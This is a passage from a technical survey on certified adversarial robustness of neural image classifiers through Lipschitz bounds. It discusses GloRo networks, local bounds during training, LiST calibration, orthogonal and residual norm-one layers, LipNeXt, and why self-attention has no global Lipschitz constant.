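A penalty on the layers' spectral norms would shrink only the two norms equal to 3. Reducing both by 10% raises the radius from 0.189 to 0.21, because they contribute more to the bound than to the margin. But the penalty doesn't depend on the training images, so it shrinks a matrix just as much even when that ruins the margins.

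Tsuzuku and colleagues compared four ways of training the SVHN network by attacking it with input changes of increasing length. One of the four, used in Parseval networks, pushes the weight matrices toward orthogonality.

| Training | Accuracy, no attack | Length 0.2 | Length 0.5 | Length 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| weight decay | 98.3% | 72.4% | 21.0% | 2.0% |
| Parseval network | 98.3% | 71.4% | 17.9% | 0.9% |
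| spectral norm penalty | 98.3% | 73.7% | 20.4% | 1.4% |
| Lipschitz-margin training | 96.4% | 86.9% | 55.1% | 17.7% |

The two norm-based methods did no better than weight decay, and none of the three gave comparable certified radii. Tsuzuku and colleagues say this is because these methods don't enlarge the margins and because the multipliers in batch normalization undid the limits on the convolutions. The accuracies under attack are only upper limits, since a stronger attack could lower them.

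Adversarial training runs an attack on the training images at each step and trains the network on the altered versions. This often makes networks much harder to fool, but it doesn't prove that other changes will fail, because the network has only learned to resist those the attack found. It also doesn't necessarily make a proof easier. In an adversarially trained version of the small image network, even the sampled local slopes would have given radii less than half the distances at which DeepFool succeeded.

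### Networks that can decline to certify

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, build the robustness check into the classifier itself. Their GloRo networks have one extra output, which means "not certified". If j is the class with the highest ordinary logit, the value of the extra output is the largest of

logit i + ε·K_ij

over all rivals i, where K_ij is an upper bound on how fast the lead of j over i can change. If the extra output is the highest of all, the network declines to certify the input. Otherwise it predicts class j, and no change of length up to ε can alter the ordinary network's prediction.

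For the small network, the pairwise constant computed from the last layer's rows is 9.49, so at (1, 0.2) with ε = 0.2, the extra output is 0.6 + 1.90 = 2.50. This is below the correct logit of 3, so the network certifies the input, although Lipschitz-margin training with the √2 rule counts it as a failure. Leino and colleagues also describe a simpler version that bounds each logit separately and adds the two constants. Here the constants are 3 and 9, so the extra output is exactly 3, equal to the correct logit.

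Training treats "not certified" as a class that is never the right answer. The ordinary cross-entropy loss then penalizes both wrong predictions and correct ones that the bound can't certify. This method adds a single logit, set by the class closest to overtaking the predicted one, whereas Lipschitz-margin training raises every wrong logit. Classes whose boundaries lie far away don't affect the added logit. Leino and colleagues got better results by separating accuracy from certification in the loss. Their preferred loss is the cross-entropy of the ordinary logits plus a penalty for the difference between the outputs with and without the extra class.

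A GloRo network's extra output also guarantees that any two inputs certified at radius ε/2 and at most ε apart get the same class, even if they are unlike any training image. Their midpoint is within ε/2 of both, so the ordinary network must assign it the same class as each of them. Leino and colleagues call this property global robustness. A network that always outputs "not certified" has it too, so the property is useful only if the network is also accurate. Certification doesn't guarantee that a prediction is correct.

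#### The results

On MNIST, GloRo networks reached a certified robust accuracy of about 63% at a radius of 1.58, about 15 points above the best earlier method with a deterministic guarantee. For color photographs, researchers commonly use a radius of 36/255 ≈ 0.141, which is enough to change 1,296 of the 3,072 values in a 32-by-32 image by one level each. At this radius, GloRo networks reached 58% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of such photographs, and 22% on the harder Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200. These were gains of about seven and two points.

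Certification takes little computation because the global bound is the same for every image. Leino and colleagues certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set in under half a second, while randomized smoothing, which uses a network's most common prediction over many noisy copies of each image, took more than ten hours. Smoothing usually certifies more images, but its guarantee is statistical and allows a small rate of false certificates. The GloRo guarantee has no such error rate in exact arithmetic, although researchers later found a numerical flaw in its implementation.

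### Does a global bound have to be weaker?

For a fixed network, a global bound can certify no more than local bounds, because a local constant is never larger than the global one. Leino and colleagues argue that this limit does not apply if the network can change. They prove that if local constants certify every point in a finite set at radius ε, some other classifier gives the same predictions on those points and certifies them all with its global constant.

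For example, suppose g rises from 0 to 5 between x = 1 and x = 1.1 and is flat elsewhere, and the sign of g(x) − 2.5 decides the class. At x = 0 and x = 2, local constants certify a radius of 0.9, while the global constant of 50 certifies only 0.05. The sign of x − 1 gives each point the same class as before, but this function has a global constant of 1, which certifies a radius of 1 at both points.

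Certified points of different classes must be more than 2ε apart, because otherwise the midpoint between them would need two classes. The general construction likewise gives every input the class of the nearest of these points. Its output is the distance to the nearest place where the class changes, positive on one side and negative on the other. This output never changes faster than the input, and each of the points lies more than ε from a change of class. Leino and colleagues state the theorem for two classes and extend it to more.

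The theorem is an incomplete argument for training with global bounds. It covers only a fixed list of points, and the constructed classifier gives any new image the class of the nearest image on the list, which is usually a poor way to recognize photographs. A better classifier for new images might have to be steep in some places and flat in others, and then local bounds would help. Leino and colleagues themselves add that training may not find a suitable network, and that the product bound may be loose even if the true global constant is small.

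For the GloRo networks, the largest slope that an optimizer could find was 83% of the product bound on MNIST, 70% on CIFAR-10 and 47% on Tiny-ImageNet. In ordinary networks, the bound can exceed the largest slope found by several orders of magnitude. On CIFAR-10, replacing the bounds with the slopes found would raise certified robust accuracy from 58% to 64%. The true global constants can't be lower than those slopes, so calculating the constants exactly would add at most about six percentage points for that network.

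Unlike the constructed classifier, the networks didn't become equally steep everywhere. Their average local slope around the test images was only 6 to 35% of the global bound. These are lower estimates, so the true slopes may be higher, but they suggest that local bounds could still certify more than the global bound does.

### Local bounds during training

Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2021 in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*. When computing the bound for each image, they leave out the units that must stay off within the chosen radius. Avant and Morgansen had done this for networks that were already trained, but Huang and colleagues do it in the training loss, so the network can learn to switch off the units that contribute most to the bound.

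They also cap each ReLU at a trainable upper limit, because a unit whose input stays above the cap has a constant output, just like a unit that stays off. Suppose we cap the small network's first unit at 2. At (1, 0.2) this unit's input is 3, and the unit stays at the cap for any change shorter than 1/3. Only the second unit can still vary, which reduces the matrices to diag(0, 1) and diag(0, 3) and the bound from 9 to 3. The cap also lowers the margin from 2.4 to 1.4, but the certified radius still rises from 0.189 to 0.33.

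The table gives Huang and colleagues' figures for CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255. All the networks have six convolutional and two fully connected layers. BCP, an earlier method by Lee and colleagues, combines ranges for individual units with a global Lipschitz bound. The MinMax activation sorts its inputs in pairs and, like ReLU, has Lipschitz constant 1.

| Training | Activation | Accuracy | Certified robust accuracy |
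|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz-margin training | ReLU | 63.1% | 38.1% |
| GloRo | ReLU | 70.7% | 49.3% |
| BCP | ReLU | 65.7% | 51.3% |
| BCP with local bounds | ReLU | 70.7% | 54.3% |
| GloRo | MinMax | 77.0% | 58.4% |
| BCP with local bounds | MinMax | 77.4% | 60.7% |

Much of GloRo's success came from the activation function. With ReLU, it certified fewer images than BCP in this comparison, although Leino and colleagues report that GloRo with ReLU at least matches BCP. With either activation, the local bounds certified more images than GloRo's global bounds, by 2.3 points for MinMax. By the theorem, a suitable network with a small global constant exists, but training on a global bound hadn't produced one that did as well.

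Local bounds helped much less when Huang and colleagues applied them only after training. Applying them to an already trained BCP network raised certified robust accuracy from 51.3% to 51.8%, while using them during training gave 54.3%. A network adapts to the bound in its training loss, so applying a different bound afterward may improve the result only a little.

That adaptation can fail if the bound in the loss is inaccurate. Local norms differ from image to image, so power iteration needs a separate starting vector for each. When Huang and colleagues started from random vectors and ran only two iterations, training produced a network with 76.7% accuracy and a certified robust accuracy of 0.5%. Power iteration had underestimated the norms, so the number that training kept small wasn't an upper bound. Saving the vectors from the previous pass through the data solved the problem but required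 extra memory.

Local bounds also make certification slower. In one layer, power iteration took 137 rounds on average. But only 13.8% of the test images needed a local bound, because the global bound certified 51.0%, and an attack succeeded or the network was wrong on the other 35.2%.

### Putting the radius into the loss

The losses so far reward a network for passing at one chosen radius. In *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023) instead add to the cross-entropy a penalty that decreases as the certified radius grows. For each correctly classified image, they compute this radius by dividing the lead over each rival by its pairwise constant and taking the smallest result. Multiplying all logits by the same factor doesn't change the penalty, so training can lower it only by improving the ratio of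 lead to bound. Because the minimum isn't differentiable everywhere, they replace it with a smooth formula that takes all the rivals into account and never exceeds the true minimum.

Their method also uses a tighter global bound, which they call LipLT. It rests on the identity ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2, which splits the small network into two parts:

f(x) = ½W₂W₁x + ½W₂|W₁x|

The matrix W₂W₁ triples every vector, so the first part has constant 1.5. Taking absolute values never increases distances, so the second part has a constant of at most ½ · 3 · 3 = 4.5. Adding them gives a bound of 6, halfway between the true constant of 3 and the product bound of 9. This bound is tighter than the product bound because the first part multiplies the matrices before taking a norm, which preserves information about directions. For deeper networks, the number of norms to compute grows with the square of the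 depth, but a graphics processor can compute many of them in parallel.

On an MNIST network that Fazlyab and colleagues trained this way, LipLT reduced the average pairwise constant from 266 to 64. At radius 1.58, the product of norms certified barely 1% of the test images, while LipLT certified 63%. The gap is this large partly because the training loss included LipLT but did not directly penalize the product.

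On CIFAR-10, the method reached a certified robust accuracy of 64.2% with ordinary ReLUs, about ten points more than Huang and colleagues' ReLU network of the same type. Two other claims are weaker. Fazlyab and colleagues report a lead of 7.5 points on MNIST, but they compare their result with the 50.1% that GloRo reached with ReLU, and GloRo had already reached about 63% with MinMax. They describe their 18.0% on Tiny-ImageNet as on par with the best methods, although their own comparison includes one with 23.4%.

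### Temperature and the price of accuracy

Every method here gives up some ordinary accuracy. How much depends largely on the temperature τ, a number in the loss that divides the logits before softmax. Scaling the logits this way after training changes no prediction or radius. In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) credit Béthune and coworkers with showing in 2022 that, for networks with a Lipschitz constant fixed at 1, τ controls the entire tradeoff between accuracy and robustness.

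Suppose a network can't do well on both of two training images. In one solution, the correct class leads by 0.1 on each image. In the other, it leads by 1 on the first image and trails by 0.1 on the second. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss on an image with lead m is log(1 + e^(−m/τ)).

| Solution | Leads | Total loss, τ = 1 | Total loss, τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| both correct | 0.1 and 0.1 | 1.29 | 0.0001 |
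| one correct | 1 and −0.1 | 1.06 | 10.0 |

For two examples, the training loss at temperature 1 is lower when one is misclassified and the other is correct by a large margin than when both are correct by tiny margins. At temperature 0.01, the order reverses. Because the Lipschitz constant is fixed, a larger margin gives a larger certified radius.

Chiron and colleagues point out that changing the temperature τ is equivalent to changing the network's Lipschitz constant. Training a network with constant 1 at temperature 1/32 is the same as training one with constant 32 at temperature 1, because the loss is computed from the same numbers. They therefore drop τ and choose the Lipschitz constant L instead.

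### LiST: choosing the constant by calibration

Lipschitz Scaling Training (LiST) chooses L by how well the network's confidence matches its accuracy. In a calibrated classifier, for example, 80% of the predictions given a probability of 0.8 are correct. The standard fix for a poorly calibrated network is temperature scaling, which divides the logits by the number T that gives the lowest loss on held-out data. T is above 1 if the network is overconfident and below 1 if it is underconfident.

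After every pass, LiST measures T on a tenth of the training data and divides L by it. If T is 2, the network is overconfident and LiST halves L. On CIFAR-10, L first rose, then fell until T was close to 1, and settled near 34.7. Starting values from 0.01 to 10 led to final values within 3% of one another. The network has 18 layers, each built with the same limit on its norm, and L is the product of these limits, so an L of 34.7 allows each layer a norm of about 1.22. Once L settles, it stays fixed while training continues on all the data.

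Training one network and rescaling its logits doesn't reveal which Lipschitz constant L gives the best calibration. A network trained with L = 1 was best calibrated after Chiron and colleagues multiplied its logits by 1.85, but among networks trained with different fixed values of L, the best calibrated had L ≈ 32. Training with a larger L lets the network learn sharper distinctions, which rescaling a trained network can't add.

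The table shows their CIFAR-10 results. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points. The loss subtracts an offset ξ from the correct logit. This has the same effect as adding ξ to every other logit, so for a given L it acts like Lipschitz-margin training with ε = ξ/(√2·L).

| Training | Accuracy | Certified at 0.141 | Accuracy under attack at 0.5 | Calibration error |
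|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% | 47.5% | 23.0 |
| L = 4 | 78.2% | 62.1% | 51.8% | 13.5 |
| L = 16 | 85.5% | 47.2% | 46.1% | 3.2 |
| L = 32 | 86.7% | 30.8% | 41.9% | 1.6 |
| L = 128 | 88.6% | 0.8% | 32.8% | 5.5 |
| LiST, ξ = 0 | 86.6% | 34.5% | 43.3% | 0.8 |
| LiST, ξ = 3 | 76.9% | 63.1% | 53.0% | 1.2 |
| adversarial training | 87.0% | – | 61.9% | 7.7 |

A smaller constant isn't always safer, since the network with L = 1 does worse than the one with L = 4 in every column because the tight limit keeps it from separating the classes. Above L = 4, accuracy rises slowly while certified robust accuracy falls sharply. Part of this fall is probably because the bound fails to certify some images that are robust. At L = 128 it certifies under 1% of the images at radius 0.141, yet about a third withstand a strong attack at more than three times that radius. Adversarial training gives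 higher accuracy than both LiST networks, with and without an attack, but provides no certificate.

The certified figure for LiST with ξ = 0 is uncertain. Chiron and colleagues report an average of 34.5% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, but elsewhere in the paper they give 25.8% for what appears to be the same setting.

Chiron and colleagues call the calibrated constant a principled point on the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. It is convenient, but calibration doesn't determine how large a radius someone needs, and with ξ = 0 LiST certifies far fewer images than the network with L = 4. With ξ = 3, LiST nearly matches that network's accuracy and certified robust accuracy and is much better calibrated. However, the comparison leaves out temperature scaling, which could be applied to the L = 4 network after training and would probably correct much of its calibration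 error without changing its predictions or radii. LiST's clearer benefit is that it avoids training a separate network for each candidate value of L, although its one run on CIFAR-10 took about 2,200 passes through the data.

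## Layers built to have norm one

A limit on a layer's norm, like the one in LiST, restricts only the direction that the layer stretches most. For example, spectral normalization divides each matrix by its spectral norm, which turns the small network's matrices into diag(1, 1/3) and diag(1/3, 1). Both have norm 1, so the product bound is 1. But the network now computes ReLU(x)/3, so its true Lipschitz constant is 1/3 and the bound is still three times too large.

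Orthogonal layers remove this excess because they preserve the length of a change in any direction, so misalignment between layers no longer inflates the product of their norms. Ten orthogonal matrices multiply to another orthogonal matrix, so the product of their norms and the norm of their product are both 1. For ten large Gaussian matrices, the product of the norms is 1,024 and the norm of the product is about 5.3. If both matrices in the small network are the identity, the network computes ReLU(x) with a bound of 1, and the certified radius at (1, 0.2) is 0.8/√2 ≈ 0.566, the exact distance to the decision boundary.

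ReLUs that stay off can still make the bound loose.

Orthogonal layers also help training. Prach and Lampert explain in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* (2022) that if layers of norm 1 preserve length in different directions, most signals shrink as they pass through the network. Ten copies of the normalized small network in a row would shrink every output by a factor of 3¹⁰ = 59,049. The margins and the backpropagated gradients shrink too. *LipSSD* (2026), which describes an object detector made of orthogonal convolutions, cites weakened gradients as the reason to control all the singular values, not just the largest.

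### Turning any matrix into an orthogonal one

An ordinary gradient step changes the entries of a matrix independently, so an orthogonal matrix doesn't stay orthogonal. Most constructions therefore train an unrestricted matrix A and compute an orthogonal matrix W from it at every step. After training, the network needs only W, so it runs at normal speed.

Two formulas start from S = A − Aᵀ, which is skew-symmetric, meaning that Sᵀ = −S. The matrix exponential is

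W = exp(S) = I + S + S²/2 + S³/6 + …

Its transpose is exp(−S), which is also its inverse, so W is orthogonal. If S has rows (0, −θ) and (θ, 0), then W rotates the plane by the angle θ. The Cayley transform replaces the infinite sum with a matrix inverse:

W = (I − S)⁻¹(I + S)

For the same S, the Cayley transform gives a rotation of the plane by 2·arctan(θ). The angle approaches a half turn as θ grows but never reaches it. In general, as Luo and colleagues note, the Cayley transform can't produce an orthogonal matrix that exactly reverses any direction.

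Both formulas take a lot of computation for convolutions. An implementation has to cut off the exponential's sum, and Prach and Lampert note that skew orthogonal convolutions, which use this formula, need many terms for a good approximation. The Cayley transform requires inverting a matrix as large as the layer's input, unless the image wraps around at its edges and the kernel is as large as the image, in which case a Fourier transform reduces the computation.

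Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, use a method by Björck and Bowie from 1971 that moves a matrix toward the closest orthogonal one. In its simplest form, each round replaces A by

(3/2)A − (1/2)AAᵀA,

which turns every singular value σ into 1.5σ − 0.5σ³. For diag(1, 1/3), the smaller value rises from 0.33 to 0.48, 0.67, 0.85, 0.97 and 0.999 in five rounds, while the larger one stays at 1. Starting from any value between 0 and √3, the result lies between 0 and 1, so stopping early leaves some directions too short but never pushes the norm above 1. Anil and colleagues ran two or three rounds at each training step, and 15 or more at the end of training.

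### Almost-orthogonal layers

Prach and Lampert's method, AOL, only rescales the columns of a matrix. For a free matrix P, it computes PᵀP, adds up the absolute values in each row, and divides column i of P by the square root of the i-th sum:

W = PD, where D is diagonal and Dᵢᵢ = (Σⱼ |PᵀP|ᵢⱼ)^(−1/2)

The norm of W is at most 1. To see this, take a vector v of length 1 and let w = Dv. Since 2|wᵢwⱼ| ≤ wᵢ² + wⱼ²,

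‖Pw‖² = Σᵢⱼ (PᵀP)ᵢⱼ wᵢwⱼ ≤ Σᵢ (Σⱼ |PᵀP|ᵢⱼ) wᵢ² = Σᵢ vᵢ² = 1.

For P = diag(3, 1), the row sums of PᵀP are 9 and 1, so AOL divides the columns of P by the square roots, 3 and 1, and returns the identity, whereas spectral normalization returns diag(1, 1/3). AOL's result is orthogonal whenever the columns of P are perpendicular. The columns aren't perpendicular if P has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and the rescaled matrix then scales one direction by 1 and the perpendicular direction by only 0.41.

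The method doesn't force the columns to be perpendicular. But large margins are harder to reach with a matrix that shrinks some directions, so training tends to move away from such matrices, and Prach and Lampert found that the trained weights came close to orthogonal. The method needs no iteration, and for convolutions the amount of computation for the scaling factors depends on the size of the kernel, not the image.

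### What norm-one ReLU networks can't compute

Layers of norm 1 restrict which functions a ReLU network can compute. The absolute value has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and a ReLU network can compute it as

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The first matrix has the entries 1 and −1 and the second has 1 and 1, so both norms are √2 and the product bound is 2. Rescaling the hidden units can't lower the bound. Dividing each matrix by √2 gives two layers of norm 1, but the network then computes |x|/2 instead of |x|.

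A Lipschitz bound of 2 on a function whose true constant is 1 halves the certified radius. Suppose the sign of |x| − 1 decides between two classes. At x = 3, the score is 2 and the nearest boundary, x = 1, is 2 away. The certified radius is 2 with the true constant but only 1 with the bound.

Additional layers don't solve the problem. Anil and colleagues consider networks with one output whose weight matrices all have spectral norm at most 1 and whose activations act on each coordinate separately, never decrease, and have Lipschitz constant at most 1. They prove that if such a network's steepness is exactly 1 at almost every input, it computes a linear function plus a constant. The steepness of |x| is 1 everywhere except at zero, but |x| doesn't have this form, so none of these networks can compute it. Anil and colleagues credit Huster and coworkers with showing in 2018 that ReLU networks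 with this kind of norm limit can't even approximate |x|.

The proof follows the gradient backward through the network, starting from the last layer's row of weights, which has length at most 1. Each activation layer multiplies the vector's entries by slopes between 0 and 1, and each weight layer multiplies the vector by a transposed matrix of norm at most 1. None of these steps can lengthen the vector, so if its final length is 1, none of them shortened it either. Slopes between 0 and 1 preserve a vector's length only if they equal 1 wherever the vector has a nonzero entry, so the activation layers leave the vector unchanged. The gradient is therefore the same at almost every input, and the function is linear up to a constant.

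The argument fails if an activation can have slope −1, because multiplying some entries by −1 preserves the length but changes the vector. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to an absolute-value activation, and it doesn't apply to sorting either. Anil and colleagues' GroupSort divides the coordinates into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two, it is the MinMax activation that GloRo used. At any input without ties, sorting only rearranges coordinates, so it preserves the length of every small change and every gradient.

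With MinMax, two layers of norm 1 can compute |x|. The first layer outputs x/√2 and −x/√2. MinMax sorts them into |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2, and the last layer subtracts the second from the first and divides by √2 to get |x|.

Anil and colleagues also found that norm-limited ReLU networks keep most of their units active during training. This preserves the gradient but makes the network nearly linear, which probably explains much of GloRo's nine-point gain on CIFAR-10 from using MinMax instead of ReLU.

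The theorem also limits how exact a certificate can be. In a signed distance classifier, as Brau and colleagues call it, the score is the signed distance to the decision boundary, so the certified radius is the true distance. The classifier in Leino and colleagues' theorem is an example. Such classifiers have steepness 1 almost everywhere, so a chain of norm-one layers with ReLUs can be a signed distance classifier only if its boundary is flat.

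Anil and colleagues prove that if a network with norm-limited weights has steepness 1 almost everywhere, every weight matrix can be replaced by one whose singular values all equal 1 without changing the function, so requiring orthogonal layers excludes none of these functions. They also show that GroupSort networks with suitable norm limits can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with one output. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves the same for a class of residual networks. Neither approximation result guarantees that a network of practical size is enough, or that training will find it.

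### Residual layers of norm one

A residual block can get around the theorem with ordinary ReLUs because it isn't a plain chain of layers. Meunier and coworkers' convex potential layer (CPL) computes

x − (2/‖W‖²)·W ReLU(Wᵀx + b).

The usual rule for residual blocks gives a bound of 1 + 2 = 3, but the true constant is at most 1. If two inputs differ by d, the ReLUs multiply each coordinate of Wᵀd by some number between 0 and 1. Writing those numbers as a diagonal matrix Λ, the outputs differ by

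(I − 2WΛWᵀ/‖W‖²)d.

The matrix WΛWᵀ is symmetric with eigenvalues between 0 and ‖W‖², so the matrix in front of d has eigenvalues between −1 and 1 and can't lengthen d.

With one unit, W = 1 and b = 0, the block computes x − 2·ReLU(x), which is −|x|. A ReLU network can therefore compute the absolute value with a proven Lipschitz constant of 1.

The guarantee depends on the value used for ‖W‖. If power iteration underestimates it by 3%, the factor of 2 in this example becomes 2.13, and the block has a slope of −1.13 for positive x.

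Araujo and coworkers' SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL) avoids power iteration. It replaces ‖W‖² with a separate number for each unit,

Tᵢ = Σⱼ |WᵀW|ᵢⱼ · qⱼ/qᵢ,

where the positive numbers qᵢ are trained along with the weights. If all of them are equal, these are the row sums that AOL uses. The block has constant at most 1 whenever diag(T) − WᵀW is positive semidefinite. Semidefinite programs search for numbers that satisfy such a condition, but this formula satisfies it automatically. Wang and Manchester's Sandwich layers apply the same idea to LipSDP, so that every setting of the trainable numbers meets its conditions for the chosen bound.

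### LipNeXt

All these formulas add computation to every training step, and the networks built with them were small by current standards. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained image classifiers with one and two billion parameters, whereas the earlier models in their ImageNet comparison had at most 86 million.

#### Updating a matrix without leaving the orthogonal ones

Hu and colleagues train the orthogonal matrices directly. The set of orthogonal matrices is a curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all matrices. A step along it has the form

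W ← W·exp(Δ),

where Δ is a skew-symmetric matrix computed from the gradient. Since exp(Δ) is orthogonal, so is the new W.

Computing the exponential exactly would take too long, but large models need small learning rates, which keep Δ small. When the Frobenius norm of Δ is below 0.05, Hu and colleagues use only I + Δ + Δ²/2. For norms between 0.05 and 1, they add one or two more terms, and above 1 they compute the full exponential.

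The three-term version stretches some directions by up to two parts in ten million. It never shrinks any direction, so these errors don't cancel, and over 100,000 steps they could add up to 2%. Hu and colleagues therefore compute a singular value decomposition of each matrix after every pass through the data and reset all the singular values to 1. Leaving out this correction lowered certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about one point.

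#### Shifts instead of convolutions

A classifier has to combine information from neighboring pixels, normally with convolutions. Hu and colleagues considered convolutions that process each channel separately, on images that wrap around at the edges. They state that such a convolution preserves all lengths only if its kernel has a single nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. A convolution with that kernel only shifts the image, and reverses its sign if the weight is −1.

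The statement needs a condition on the image size, and the last step of the published proof has a gap. For example, on a ring of three pixels, a kernel with weights 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3 also preserves every length. The statement is true for images at least twice as wide as the kernel, which covers the usual 3-by-3 kernels. To preserve lengths, a kernel must be perpendicular to every shifted copy of itself. If it has several nonzero weights, some shift makes only the first and last of them overlap, and their product isn't zero, so the kernel can't preserve lengths.

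LipNeXt therefore uses shifts. At each position in the image it has a vector with one number per channel, and a block transforms these vectors as follows:

1. Add a trained number to each position, so that the network can tell positions apart.
2. Multiply every vector by an orthogonal matrix R.
3. Move a sixteenth of the channels one pixel to the left, a sixteenth to the right, a sixteenth up and a sixteenth down.
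4. Multiply every vector by Rᵀ and then by another orthogonal matrix M, and add a bias.
5. Take the absolute value of three quarters of the channels.

The first four steps preserve the distance between any two inputs, and the last can't increase it, so the block has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Without the shifts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%. Shifting all the channels gave 79.0%, perhaps because the network then lost information about where features had been.

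The activation in step 5 is closely related to MinMax. The larger of two numbers a and b is (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2, so rotating the pair by 45 degrees, taking the absolute value of one coordinate and rotating back sorts the pair. Up to these rotations, MinMax is equivalent to taking the absolute value of half the channels. Taking the absolute value of three quarters of them worked slightly better.

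#### The results

The table gives Hu and colleagues' figures for CIFAR-10, without additional training images.

| Construction | Parameters | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley transform | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 32.1% |
| matrix exponential | 27 million | 76.3% | 62.6% | 36.0% |
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 49.0% |
| CPL | 236 million | 78.5% | 64.4% | 33.0% |
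| SLL | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 47.1% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |

The larger LipNeXt is more accurate than the smaller one but certifies fewer images at the larger radius. Hu and colleagues attribute this kind of decline to overfitting, since CIFAR-10 is small. After they added synthetic images from a diffusion model to the training data, a version with 512 million parameters reached 92.7% accuracy and certified 81.7% of images at radius 36/255 and 55.8% at 108/255.

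The networks in the table also differ in size and training, so the table exaggerates how much the choice of construction matters. In a second comparison, seven earlier methods all used synthetic images and had 59 to 83 million parameters, and their certified robust accuracy at 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%. One of them, which reached 78.1%, appears to penalize the layers' norms without making the layers orthogonal.

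ImageNet is much harder, with 1,000 classes and larger images. LiResNet, an earlier network, includes the product of its blocks' norms in its loss, while BRONet uses orthogonal convolutions computed with Fourier transforms. Each pair of numbers lists ordinary accuracy first and certified robust accuracy second.

| Model | Parameters | Trained for ε = 36/255 | Trained for ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
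| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% / 37.6% | – |
| BRONet with synthetic images | 86 million | 52.3% / 40.7% | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

Hu and colleagues trained a separate model for each radius, so no single network achieves both results. They report a gain of 3 points at 36/255, but LipNeXt leads BRONet trained with synthetic images by only half a point and is 23 times as large. LipNeXt wasn't trained with synthetic images, so it might improve with them. The gain of 8 points at ε = 1 is more impressive, although LiResNet is the only competitor in the table at that radius.

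On 400 of the ImageNet classes, Hu and colleagues widened a 32-layer network in steps that each doubled its parameters. Each doubling raised certified robust accuracy at ε = 1 by 1.6 to 2 points, for a total rise from 22.9% to 30.0%. Increasing the depth from 64 to 128 layers at a fixed width didn't help.

#### Randomized smoothing

The radius ε = 1 is common in work on randomized smoothing, the main alternative for large images. Randomized smoothing classifies an image by a vote over noisy copies of it, and the certified radius grows with the winning class's share of the vote. The method treats the underlying classifier as a black box, so it also works for networks without a useful Lipschitz bound.

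Smoothing can issue false certificates because it can only estimate that share from a sample. According to Hu and colleagues, smoothing papers usually keep the rate of false certificates below 0.1%. Certifying one image takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the network, so most papers test no more than 1,000 images. LipNeXt needs one run, and its certificate is deterministic.

Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1% error rate makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses. But their best model at ε = 1 misclassifies 59% of images without any attack, which would be a bigger problem in such uses. Their tables contain no smoothing results, so they don't show which method certifies more images at that radius.

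### A plain product bound with sines and cosines

Kuang and colleagues question whether special layers are necessary. They keep ordinary weight matrices and the plain product bound, but use an activation that turns each number y into the pair (cos y, sin y). The squares of the two slopes, −sin y and cos y, add up to 1, so a small change in y always produces a change of the same length in the pair, whereas a ReLU's output stays at zero when a negative input changes slightly.

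It also makes biases unnecessary. Biases can determine whether hidden units cancel, but the product bound ignores them. A sum of shifted sine waves can always be written without shifts:

w₁ sin(x + b₁) + w₂ sin(x + b₂) = A cos x + B sin x,

where A and B depend on the weights and biases. For example, sin(x) + sin(x + π) is always zero. Written with biases, it has a product bound of 2. Written with A and B, both of which are zero, its bound is 0.

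Kuang and colleagues add μ times the product bound to the training loss. They occasionally multiply μ by the ratio of the current bound to the target, which increases μ if the bound is above the target.

On MNIST, the method had a lower training loss than Sandwich, AOL, CPL and SLL at seven of ten target bounds between 10 and 100. CPL had the lowest loss at the three tightest bounds, from 10 to 16.7. At a bound of 100, the method's loss was 2.5 times lower than Sandwich's.

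This is limited evidence against the special constructions. The losses at the looser bounds are tiny, below one millionth for the best methods, and test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method at every bound. Kuang and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include certified robust accuracy, which depends on the margins for new images. They also left sorting activations out of this experiment because those took too long to run. The experiment does show that the product bound needn't be a handicap if training keeps it small, even with unrestricted weight matrices. At a bound of 100, an ordinary ReLU network trained with the same penalty also had a lower loss than all four constructions.

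The advantage was clearer for autoencoders, which compress an image into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. Kuang and colleagues limited each network's Lipschitz constant to 1, using a measure of distance that the network learned. The sine-cosine network's reconstruction error was 12 to 24% below that of principal component analysis, the best possible linear method. Every other network, including those with sorting activations, did about as well as the linear method or worse.

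### Why attention has no global constant

LipNeXt borrows much of its layout from transformers but leaves out self-attention. A transformer represents each piece of text, called a token, by a vector. Self-attention replaces each token's vector with a weighted average over all the tokens. The weights are a softmax of dot products between the token's vector and the others, after multiplication by trained matrices. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in 2021 that this operation has no finite global Lipschitz constant.

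Three tokens with one number each are enough to see why. Let the numbers be 0, t and −t, and let all the trained matrices be 1. The first token's dot products with the three tokens are all zero, so it gives each of them a weight of 1/3 and its output is 0. Now change the first token from 0 to a small number δ. Its dot products with the other two become δt and −δt, so it gives more weight to t and less to −t. Its output changes by about

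((2t² + 1)/3)·δ.

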